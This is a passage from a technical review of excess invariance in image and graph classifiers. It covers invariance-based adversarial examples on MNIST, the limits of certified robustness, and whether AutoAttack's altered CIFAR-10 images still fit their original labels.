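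Removing the planted pixel leaves an ordinary digit, and the networks trained on cross-entropy failed on most of these digits. These failures matter more clearly than failures on the joined images in the earlier experiments, which no camera would take. The insect classifier that had learned to respond to foliage failed in much the same way, though foliage, unlike the planted pixel, is not an artificial cue. Independence cross-entropy helps because it trains the network to use every cue that predicts the label. It doesn't distinguish the cue the developers care about from the others, which may be why it helped less when the textures matched the wrong digits.

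### Features inside adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. This makes some digit classifiers more invariant, as the next section describes. But Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that it made a network's internal features less invariant. They compared the outputs of the layer just before the logits in ResNet-50 networks trained with and without adversarial training.

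In one experiment, researchers adjusted a source image until its features matched those of a target image. In an ordinary network, the adjusted image still looked almost exactly like the source, so two pictures with nothing visibly in common had nearly the same features. In an adversarially trained network, the adjusted image resembled the target, even when the target's class was not in the training data.

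The two findings are compatible, because the adjusted image in the ordinary network shows both of the errors described earlier. A tiny change to the source moved its features a long way (excess sensitivity), and they matched those of a completely different picture (excess invariance). Adversarial training makes it hard for small changes to move the features, so it also removes this kind of invariance. When Engstrom and colleagues required the adjusted image to stay close to the source, they could still match the target's features in the ordinary network, but matching them in the adversarially trained network required changes much larger than those used in training.

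A classifier may use features poorly even when they preserve most of an image. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) argues that a network can retain information about its input in a form that its final classifier cannot access. The paper also warns that adversarial training does not always produce good features. For example, in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, green is highly correlated with the class "frog".

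### Which invariances people recognise

Engstrom and colleagues judged resemblance from the pictures, whereas Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested it with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes as the same, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural image at a chosen layer. They then asked people to assign the result to one of 16 categories.

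People recognised metamers from the early layers of all ten standard vision networks but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified them correctly. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results with sounds.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training on random changes of the same size did not. In every network tested, people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images. Greater robustness did not reliably bring better recognition, and the correlation between robustness and recognition among 25 adversarially trained networks was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A robustness score is therefore a poor proxy for whether a network's invariances match people's.

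Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained without labels, and these networks' late-layer metamers were about as hard to recognise as those of ordinary classifiers. Cross-entropy is therefore only part of the explanation. The chain rule shows why it does not penalise excessive invariance, but something both kinds of network share must help to produce that invariance.

Part of the problem is specific to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding and describes metamers made by adjusting one image to match several networks at once. The late-layer metamers became recognisable with groups of convolutional networks, which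 apply the same small filters across an image, but not with groups of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. When the transformers were adversarially trained, the images looked natural but were still hard to recognise. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks, so their results are only indirect evidence about people.

A metamer may differ only slightly from the original image. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from an original while keeping the network's score for the original's class high. They measured the difference in pixels or in the activity of a middle or deep layer. They also asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories.

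People recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those from a standard one, but the advantage shrank when the search maximised the difference in deeper layers. The adversarially trained network's images were easiest to recognise when the search maximised the difference in pixels and hardest when it maximised the difference in the deep layer. For the standard network, the images from the deep layer were the easiest. Adversarial training thus seems to help most with invariance to simple changes, such as brightness and contrast, and less with more abstract ones, such as pose. The test is looser than the metamer test because it preserves only a single score, and only roughly; in one experiment, the score fell by about a third on average.

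*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) showed that adding a suitable term to the search for images with matching representations can make any network appear to share very little invariance with people. It recommends comparing networks without such terms.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, altered an image along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and measured how large each change had to be before people noticed it. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early-layer features than in its late-layer ones, so they concluded that the network matches human vision less well in its early layers. This need not conflict with the finding that metamers become unrecognisable in late layers, because the two experiments measure different errors. Metamers reveal differences that people notice but that do not change the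 network's response, while Kamao and colleagues measured changes in the network's features that people fail to notice.

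## Digit classifiers proved robust to changes that alter the digit

The ordinary networks in the previous section became too invariant without being trained to keep their answers fixed. Researchers who defend classifiers against adversarial examples do train for this, and they have made the most progress on MNIST. By 2020, some digit classifiers came with a mathematical proof that, for most images, no alteration below a certain size could change the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues made alterations below that size that turned one digit into another, and the classifier they tested kept giving the old answer, as the proof guaranteed. An earlier version of this work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), reported similar failures in classifiers that had no such proof.

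### Robust error and the two kinds of adversarial example

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A robustness test allows any alteration Δ whose size is at most the norm bound ε. Researchers measure size with different norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, so ε = 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 0.3. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

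The robust error of a classifier f is

L_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ],

where E is the average over test images x with labels y, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. An image counts as an error if even one permitted alteration moves the answer away from y, the label of the unaltered image. Robust accuracy is one minus this number. Researchers usually estimate it with an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the pixels in small steps to raise the classifier's loss while staying within the bound. An attack can miss a harmful alteration, so the estimate may be too high.

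Let O be the labelling oracle, and let x be an image that the classifier gets right. Tramèr and colleagues call an image x* within ε of x

- a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a real class and not the garbage class.

The first definition does not mention the true label of x*. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues required x* to have the same true label as x, written O(x*) = O(x), but the later definition assumes this, as is customary. When the true labels differ, a classifier that correctly labels the new digit counts as fooled.

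The second definition needs the bound for a different reason. Without it, an attacker could "alter" an 8 into any ordinary test digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8, which would show only that the classifier sometimes makes mistakes.

### Why every bound leaves one error open

The assumption about true labels would be safe if nearby images always showed the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class. Simple norms are far from meeting this condition. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. But if a 1 is drawn as a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide, moving it two pixels to the right changes 80 pixels (40 turn dark and 40 turn light), and it is still a 1.

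Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest alteration that changes the class of x, and let x₂ be the resulting image. When the distance is misaligned at x, some image x₁ of the same class as x is farther from x than x₂ is. If the testers choose a bound below ε*(x), the test excludes x₁, so a classifier can pass even if excess sensitivity makes it get x₁ wrong. If they choose a bound above ε*(x), the test includes x₂ but treats x's label as correct for it, so any classifier that passes must get x₂ wrong, which is excess invariance.

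ε*(x) differs from image to image, so a single bound for the whole dataset can be too small for some digits and too large for others. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that an aligned distance, which might seem an obvious remedy, is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance for digits could store one labelled image of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest stored one. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not.

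The proof rules out alignment, which is a stronger condition than a robustness test needs. Alignment requires any two 3s, however differently written, to be closer to each other than either is to any 5. A robustness test needs only a set of alterations that preserve the true labels of the test images. Keeping alterations within a bound below the smallest ε*(x) in the test set meets this requirement, but leaves larger harmless changes, such as the shifted stroke, untested.

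### Altering digits and asking people

The attack in the 2020 paper alters a test image, such as an 8, without using the classifier. It takes the training images of all other digits and rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%, since such changes seldom turn one digit into another. It then finds the transformed image closest to the 8, perhaps a 3, and makes the 8 more like it.

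For the ℓ0 norm, the program marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range and groups them into clusters. One cluster may contain the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3, while others contain only differences in handwriting. The program tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative model, a network trained to produce digits, to pick the result that looks most like a 3. This step halves the number of altered pixels, and the successful images differ from the originals in about 26 pixels on average.

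The simpler ℓ∞ attack picks a target digit that tends to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original.

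| Alteration | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Some of these figures probably rest on a looser rule than the 70% threshold. For the ℓ0 attack, the paper gives 55 relabelled images, 34 that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 although there were only 100 images. The text of the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 relabelled images instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, the same text gives 14 relabelled images, but the table in that paper gives 21%. The higher figures may count every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, since both papers used that rule to choose images for testing the classifiers. Even the lower counts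 show that alterations of these sizes often change the digit.

The difference between 37% and 88% at ε = 0.4 also shows how much the result depends on the attack. A person with an image editor could alter most digits successfully within the same bound, so the program's failure to alter a digit does not show that the digit's label cannot be changed.

### Defended and undefended classifiers on the altered digits

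Tramèr and colleagues next tested six classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. One was an undefended ResNet-18. Two were adversarially trained with PGD, one against ℓ∞ alterations up to 0.3 and the other against ℓ2 alterations up to 2. The fourth, "ℓ0 Sparse", is a defence against changes to a small number of pixels. The last two were ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which classifies an image by how well a generative model of each digit can reproduce it, and Binary-ABS, which does the same after turning every pixel black or white.

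In the table below, the first figure in each cell is conventional robust accuracy, which is accuracy on the original labels under PGD or a similar attack. The second is the share of relabelled images for which the classifier's label matched the human label. The two figures come from different sets of images, so they don't estimate the same quantity. An asterisk marks alterations outside the bound within which a defence is claimed to be robust.

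| Classifier | ℓ0 (about 55 relabelled images) | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 (about 21) | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 (about 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19%* | 0% / 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0% / 56%* | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16%* |
| ℓ2 PGD | 40% / 27%* | 1% / 5%* | 0% / 19%* |

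Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one in all three columns. At ε = 0.3, the two classifiers with the highest robust accuracy, ℓ∞ PGD and Binary-ABS, agreed with people on none of the relabelled images. The disagreements in the cells with asterisks are errors even though they do not contradict any claim made for the defences.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The ε = 0.3 column covers about 21 images, so the gap between 33% for the undefended classifier and 14% for ABS is only about four images. Higher robust accuracy also does not always go with lower agreement with people. Binary-ABS withstood the most ℓ0 alterations but agreed with people more often than ℓ0 Sparse or ℓ2 PGD did.

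The apparent harm from the defences also depends on which undefended classifier they are compared with. The undefended classifier in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues agreed with people on 54% of the relabelled ℓ0 images, slightly less than ABS and ℓ∞ PGD, and on none of the relabelled ℓ∞ images. With that baseline, the ℓ∞ results would show no harm from the defences.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it varies only the strength of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers of the same design against ℓ∞ alterations, with bounds from 0 to 0.4. The larger the bound in training, the less often the classifier agreed with people about the altered digits. Even classifiers trained with bounds below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one did.

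The unwanted invariance also extended to larger perturbations than the robustness did. A classifier trained at ε = 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. Training at 0.2 was enough to make a classifier do worse than an undefended one on relabelled digits at 0.3 and above. A smaller training bound therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

These results are compatible with the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarial training makes a network's internal features less invariant. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the digit experiments concern the network's final answer and allow only small alterations. A network's features can change without changing its answer.

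### What a proof of robustness establishes

An attack can fail because the attacker did not search well enough, so some researchers train classifiers whose robustness they can prove. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) presents one such method, CROWN-IBP, which builds on interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take after a permitted alteration. It then calculates a range for every number in the first layer, then the next, up to the ten final scores. If the lowest score in the labelled digit's range is higher than the highest score in any other digit's range, no permitted alteration can change the answer. CROWN-IBP combines these ranges with tighter bounds during training.

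Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proved robust on 87% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.4. They ran it on all 100 images that the program had altered at that bound, including those that people had not relabelled. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of these images, but its label matched people's for only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, its label matched people's for 12%.

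Both agreement figures follow almost directly from the human study. People relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a classifier that always repeated the old label would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The classifier was giving each image its label from before the alteration, as its developers had trained it to do. It was therefore not guessing, although the paper describes 12% as no better than chance and guessing among ten digits would score about 10%.

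The proof is correct. It shows that, for 87% of the test images, f(x′) = y for every image x′ within 0.4 of x. It does not show that y is the right label for x′, because the calculation uses the classifier's weights and the original label but not the oracle. If a change within the bound alters the digit in one of these images, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify the altered image.

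If the proof covers 87% of test images and a person can change the digit within the bound in 88% of all test images, then at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of the images fall into both groups. Each of these has an altered version that people can read and that the classifier is certain to get wrong. The classifier's robust accuracy against true labels at ε = 0.4 is therefore at most about 25%, though this estimate is rough because the 88% comes from only 50 images.

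The claim of 87% robust accuracy is about the worst permitted alteration of each image, so one counterexample per image is enough to refute it. A defender of the proof could object that a researcher made the counterexamples specially and that few digits in ordinary use would look like them. That is a fair objection only to reading 12% as the classifier's accuracy in practice.

Robustness proofs at smaller bounds may still cover only changes that preserve the digit. The human study tested no ℓ∞ alterations below 0.3, so it gives no evidence that anyone can change a digit at ε = 0.1.

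### Features that are too robust

A classifier that must be wrong about so many altered digits can still do well on ordinary ones, partly because nearly all pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most alterations smaller than 0.5, so the classifier is highly robust under the ℓ∞ norm. But if someone adds grey strokes of brightness 0.4 to a 1 until people read it as a 4, rounding erases the new strokes and the classifier still labels the image "1". Unaltered test images contain few strokes like these, so testing on them does not reveal the fault.

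The ℓ∞ distance between any two different black-and-white images is also always 1, whether they differ in a single pixel or one shows a 3 and the other an 8. Training images of different digits therefore don't come within 0.4 of each other, and a classifier can fit them all while keeping its output constant within that distance of each image.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model. Each input belongs to class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and the oracle labels each input by the sign of x₁. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. Among all the inputs that people could label, k is large. If k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But the people who assemble a dataset remove unusual inputs, which strengthens the accidental correlation between x₂ and the class. In the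 dataset, k = 1 + α, where α is small. If α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

At ε = 0.99, robust accuracy is higher for a classifier that is little better than a coin toss outside the dataset than for one that is always right. The first classifier outputs the sign of x₂. Since x₂ is +1 or −1, no permitted change can flip its sign, and the classifier's robust accuracy is about 95% (ignoring a small share of wrong labels that the model also includes). The second classifier outputs the sign of x₁, which always matches the oracle's label. Since x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5, a change of 0.6 can take it from 0.5 to −0.1, which flips both the true label and the classifier's output. Its robust accuracy is therefore zero, like that of the perfect classifier in the strips example.

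The paper gives a real example of such a feature, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and alterations of up to 0.4 barely affect it. In handwriting generally, it presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8.

Tramèr and colleagues also use the model to explain excess sensitivity. They add many features, each weakly correlated with the class, and claim that the most accurate classifier for the dataset would rely on them and that tiny changes to all of them would therefore change its prediction. This does not follow from the model as they define it. The wrong labels occur at random, so once x₁ is known, the other features add no information about the label, and the most accurate classifier can ignore them. The result for x₂ does not depend on this claim.

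### Training against both kinds of error

If developers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can use data augmentation to vary it at random during training so that the classifier cannot rely on it. In the small model, randomising x₂ would leave x₁ as the only useful feature. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted each training digit before adding the adversarial alteration. As they expected, this made high robust accuracy at large bounds harder to reach, because such accuracy requires wrong answers on some images. The classifiers also agreed with people more often about relabelled digits, but those trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended classifier.

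Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained classifiers on altered digits with corrected labels. They used the published attack to make 500 altered digits, asked ten people to label them and kept the most common answer for each. They tested the classifiers on about 100 sensitivity-based examples at ε = 0.3 and 100 handmade invariance-based examples from the earlier study.

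| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on sensitivity-based examples | Accuracy on invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training improved one kind of robustness but reduced the other, as in the earlier study. Adding the relabelled digits afterwards undid much of the gain, while training on both kinds of example together preserved most of it. Rauter and colleagues compare the classifiers by a weighted average and find joint training best when between 43% and 90% of the adversarial examples are invariance-based. An attacker who could choose would use whichever kind worked better, so the lower of the two scores may be more informative. Joint training also ranks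 first by that measure, with 71.0%, compared with 57.9% for adversarial training and zero for standard training.

Joint training still did worse than standard training on invariance-based examples, so the 500 relabelled digits limited the damage from adversarial training but gave no more protection than standard training. The scores also fluctuated widely during training. Stopping after 923 rounds gave 87% and 76%, but Rauter and colleagues don't report using separate images to choose when to stop, so these figures are probably optimistic.

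The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard classifier on altered digits with labels from the attack program, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%, worse than guessing. They conclude that the program does not label its own images correctly. The human study supports that conclusion, since many of the program's alterations changed the digit and many did not, and no fixed rule for assigning labels would be right for both. Such errors do not clearly explain why accuracy on unaltered digits fell below chance, so a fault in the training may have contributed.

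### Bounds and remedies in later work

Researchers kept using MNIST with large bounds. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods for training provably robust classifiers, reports results at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. At 0.1, plain IBP reached a proved robust accuracy of 98.25%. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) discusses published comparisons at bounds of up to 0.4. A higher score at 0.1 is probably an improvement, but at 0.3 or 0.4, part of any gain may come from classifiers keeping the old answer when the digit has changed.

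*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) calculates a limit on how high a proved score can legitimately go. The limit comes from uncertainty about which class an image belongs to, which grows when alterations blur the boundaries between classes. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, this limit is 67.49%, and the best published score rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. A limit based on the images in a dataset would probably not have exposed the failure on MNIST, because the grey, altered digits lie outside the dataset.

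Graph classifiers show the same failure, but here nobody can check the true label by eye. They classify the nodes of a network, such as users of a social media site, from each node's own features and its links to other nodes. Robustness tests add or remove a few links and assume that the node's true class stays the same. To check that assumption, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, generated artificial networks from a known formula. They could then calculate the most probable class of any node after any change, and so use the best possible classifier as the oracle.

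In one setting, adding three links to nodes of the other class changed the most probable class of 47% of the test nodes. Adding as many links as the node already had, plus two, changed it for 99%. The researchers measured how much of a classifier's apparent robustness lay beyond the point where the true class changed. This excess is 1 − R_true/R, where R is the share of a node's links that an attacker must alter to change the classifier's answer, and R_true counts only alterations that keep the true class. For a standard graph classifier, the excess was 30.3% in one setting. A stronger attack reduced it to 11.4% because it found more genuine errors before the true class changed.

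Gosch and colleagues reduced the excess from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy, by also passing the known labels of neighbouring nodes along the links. They also found rankings of classifiers by conventional robustness reliable when the attack was strong, but the rankings could change considerably when it was weak. These measurements require knowing the formula behind the data. On a real citation network, they could show only that many predictions stayed the same despite suspiciously large changes. Half of the nodes with a single link kept their predicted class after more than ten changes.

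The same paper proves that the trade-off disappears if the test uses the true class after each alteration. For a node newly added to the network, the best possible classifier then has the lowest error and no excess sensitivity or invariance. The trade-off on MNIST therefore comes from tests that keep the original label for every alteration within a fixed bound.

For photographs, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) tries to train against both errors without paying people to label every altered image. The method alternates between changes that should preserve the true label and changes that may alter it. It makes the first kind using a learned measure of visual similarity that matches human judgements fairly well. It makes the second kind by attacking a robust classifier with a large bound, because the resulting images tend to look like another class. It then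 trains the classifier towards a mixture of its own predictions for the original and the more heavily altered image, so the classifier is no longer pushed to keep the old label. The similarity measure and the classifier both serve as proxies for the oracle, and either can be wrong.

Using another robust classifier to label the altered images would also save money, but it could hide the problem. Tausani and colleagues generated images that a network trained against ℓ∞ alterations still assigned to the original class. Other networks with the same kind of training also recognised these images, even when the search had maximised the change in deep layers. This suggests that such networks share many of their invariances, so a panel of them might all mislabel the same images.

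A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer after an image has been altered so much that it no longer has a true label, which puts the failure outside the definition of an invariance-based example. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs as heavily as possible while keeping the classifier's original, correct answer unchanged. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on the unaltered images to 8% on the most heavily altered ones, for which people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The classifier still gave the original answer every time, with almost complete confidence. Digits stayed more recognisable, since a second classifier still identified 94% of the most heavily altered ones.

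Adversarial training gave no protection against this attack, which succeeded every time on both an undefended classifier and one with 45% robust accuracy. The experiment therefore could not show whether the training made the classifier more vulnerable to it. Borji also measured calibration, which looked perfect because the calculation compared the classifier's confidence with the original labels. By that standard every answer was correct, even for pictures that almost nobody could recognise.

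## An image robustness benchmark whose attacks change the correct label

The digit tests allowed a pixel's brightness to change by 0.3 or 0.4, enough to draw a visible grey stroke. The standard robustness test for small colour photographs allows a change of only 8/255, or about 0.03. Researchers generally assumed that such small changes could not alter what a picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption by looking at the altered pictures. When the test attacked the paper's most robust model, about 7% of the photographs ended up showing a different object or nothing recognisable, and the test counted the model's answers on all of them as errors.

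### How the test works

The photographs are the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A program called AutoAttack runs four attacks on the model for each image, and no attack may change any colour value by more than 8/255 of the full range. The score is the model's robust accuracy under all four attacks, measured against the original labels, and nobody checks what the altered images show.

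The public leaderboard RobustBench compares models on this test. An ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 0.0% under attack. Robust models do far better under attack but worse on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that they were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than ordinary models with the same architecture.

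If the original label still fits every altered image, as the usual reading of the score assumes, a perfect score is possible.

In April 2026, the model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 still led the leaderboard, with a score of 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also lists it first. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% for their own model in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but that model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

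A stronger attack can eliminate such small leads. MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading model, scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowered this to 73.10%. RobustBench encourages such attacks and ranks each model by its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

### Scaling laws that level off near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the losses:

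L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. This version assumes perfect synthetic images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the loss never falls below 0.48. Among the trained networks, accuracy under attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. A loss of 0.48 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

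The limit is less certain than a single figure makes it appear. An alternative formula in the same paper has a floor of 0.52, which the same conversion puts at 87%. With the image generators available at the time, the floor in the formula above rises to about 0.56, or 84%. The accuracies also come from an attack that needs less compute than AutoAttack and gives scores about one point higher. The extrapolation is also very long, since the researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, while their best model took a little over 10²¹.

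A floor in the loss could reflect a weakness in the networks or their training. It could also mean that the benchmark's labels are wrong for some of the altered images, in which case no network could legitimately score 100%.

### The 2,629 images that the model missed

Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, assigned each image to a class and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

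The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four evaluators gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They counted the other 727 as invalid. In 39% of these, which they call deceptive, the model and most of the evaluators gave the same new answer. The alterations had added features of birds, deer or dogs, for example. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object of the original class.

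| Altered test images | Number | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct (people did not label these) | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Model wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Model wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Model wrong, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 7,371/9,273 = 79.49%. This is probably slightly too high, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the model's errors. If 5% of the 7,371 images the model got right were also invalid, removing them would lower the score to 78.6%.

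There were only three evaluators, and all of them worked on the project. They knew that the images had been attacked and had an interest in explaining the limit that their scaling laws predicted. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could check the estimates.

The rule for sorting the images probably missed some invalid ones. If all four evaluators were guessing among three plausible classes, at least two would pick the original label 41% of the time, making the image "valid". GPT-4 gave the original label for only 44% of the images, but its mistakes did not inflate the count of invalid images, because under this rule an extra evaluator can only make more images valid.

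The count of 727 could also be too high, because the rule does not consider whether people could recognise the photograph before the attack. Some CIFAR-10 images are hard to make out at 32 × 32 pixels, and the model got about 630 of the 2,629 wrong before they were altered. Some of the 727 may therefore have been unclear from the start. The number of images that the attack spoiled could be somewhat above or below 727, and narrowing it down would take a larger study with outside participants.

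### The human score of 90.46%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the altered images, close to the limit from the scaling laws. They take this as evidence that invalid images cause the limit. However, people labelled only the images that the model misclassified, so the estimate assumes they would have labelled all of the other 7,371 correctly.

Working backwards from 90.46%, the three people must have given the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 images on average, or 64%. If they would have got a share a of the remaining images right, their score is

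(7,371 × a + 1,675) / 10,000.

This gives the published 90.46% with a = 1, 86.8% with a = 0.95, and 83.1% with a = 0.9. The published figure is therefore the highest value consistent with the data.

The human figure also comes from images that AutoAttack altered to fool the model, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that people might do worse on alterations designed to fool them. The model's 73.71% is its accuracy under the worst alterations found for it, but the human figure is not a worst-case measure for people.

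Invalid images account for only part of the gap between 90.46% and 100%, though the paper suggests they account for all of it. It reports that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, people got about 89% of the unaltered versions right, and the same calculation gives a human score of about 97% with no attack. About 3 of the 9.5 missing points would then come from photographs that people mislabel anyway or whose recorded labels are wrong, and about 6.5 from the attack.

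The human estimate and the scaling laws match closely partly by luck, since reasonable changes to the assumptions move either figure by several points. The roughly 284 deceptive images are stronger evidence that the test has a ceiling, because most of the people independently gave the same new answer as the model on those images.

### How the score rewards keeping the old answer

As in the digit tests, a model must keep the old label to get credit on the deceptive images, even though the object has changed. A model that matched the current leader everywhere else but kept the old label on these images would score about 76.6%. That is a gain of 2.8 points, more than the 2.6 by which the leader beat the previous best model. There is no evidence that any team has gained points this way, and AutoAttack would produce different images for a different model. But nobody could tell such a gain from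 a real improvement from the score alone.

A model can still improve by classifying valid images correctly, because the leader's 1,902 failures on such images leave 19 points to gain. If every model faced the same invalid images as the leader, any score above about 92.7% would require giving some of them the old label. Excess invariance would account for a growing share of any further gain as scores approached the ceiling.

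Attacks are also more likely to change the correct label as models become more robust. Alterations that fool an ordinary network usually look like faint noise, so the original label still fits. A robust network ignores much of that noise, so an attack on it has to change features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily. The benchmark's assumption that the original label stays correct is therefore least reliable for the models at the top of the leaderboard.

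The same mistake may occur in adversarial training, although its attacks are weaker than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training-style attack that made a photograph of a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. They do not report how many such images there are, so it is unclear how much this matters.

The study did not measure how often the leading model is already too invariant. It examined only images on which the model's answer had changed or was wrong from the start, whereas any answers that were too invariant would be among the 7,371 counted as correct. Finding them would require an attack designed to change the object, like the one on digits.

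### Later evidence on what people see

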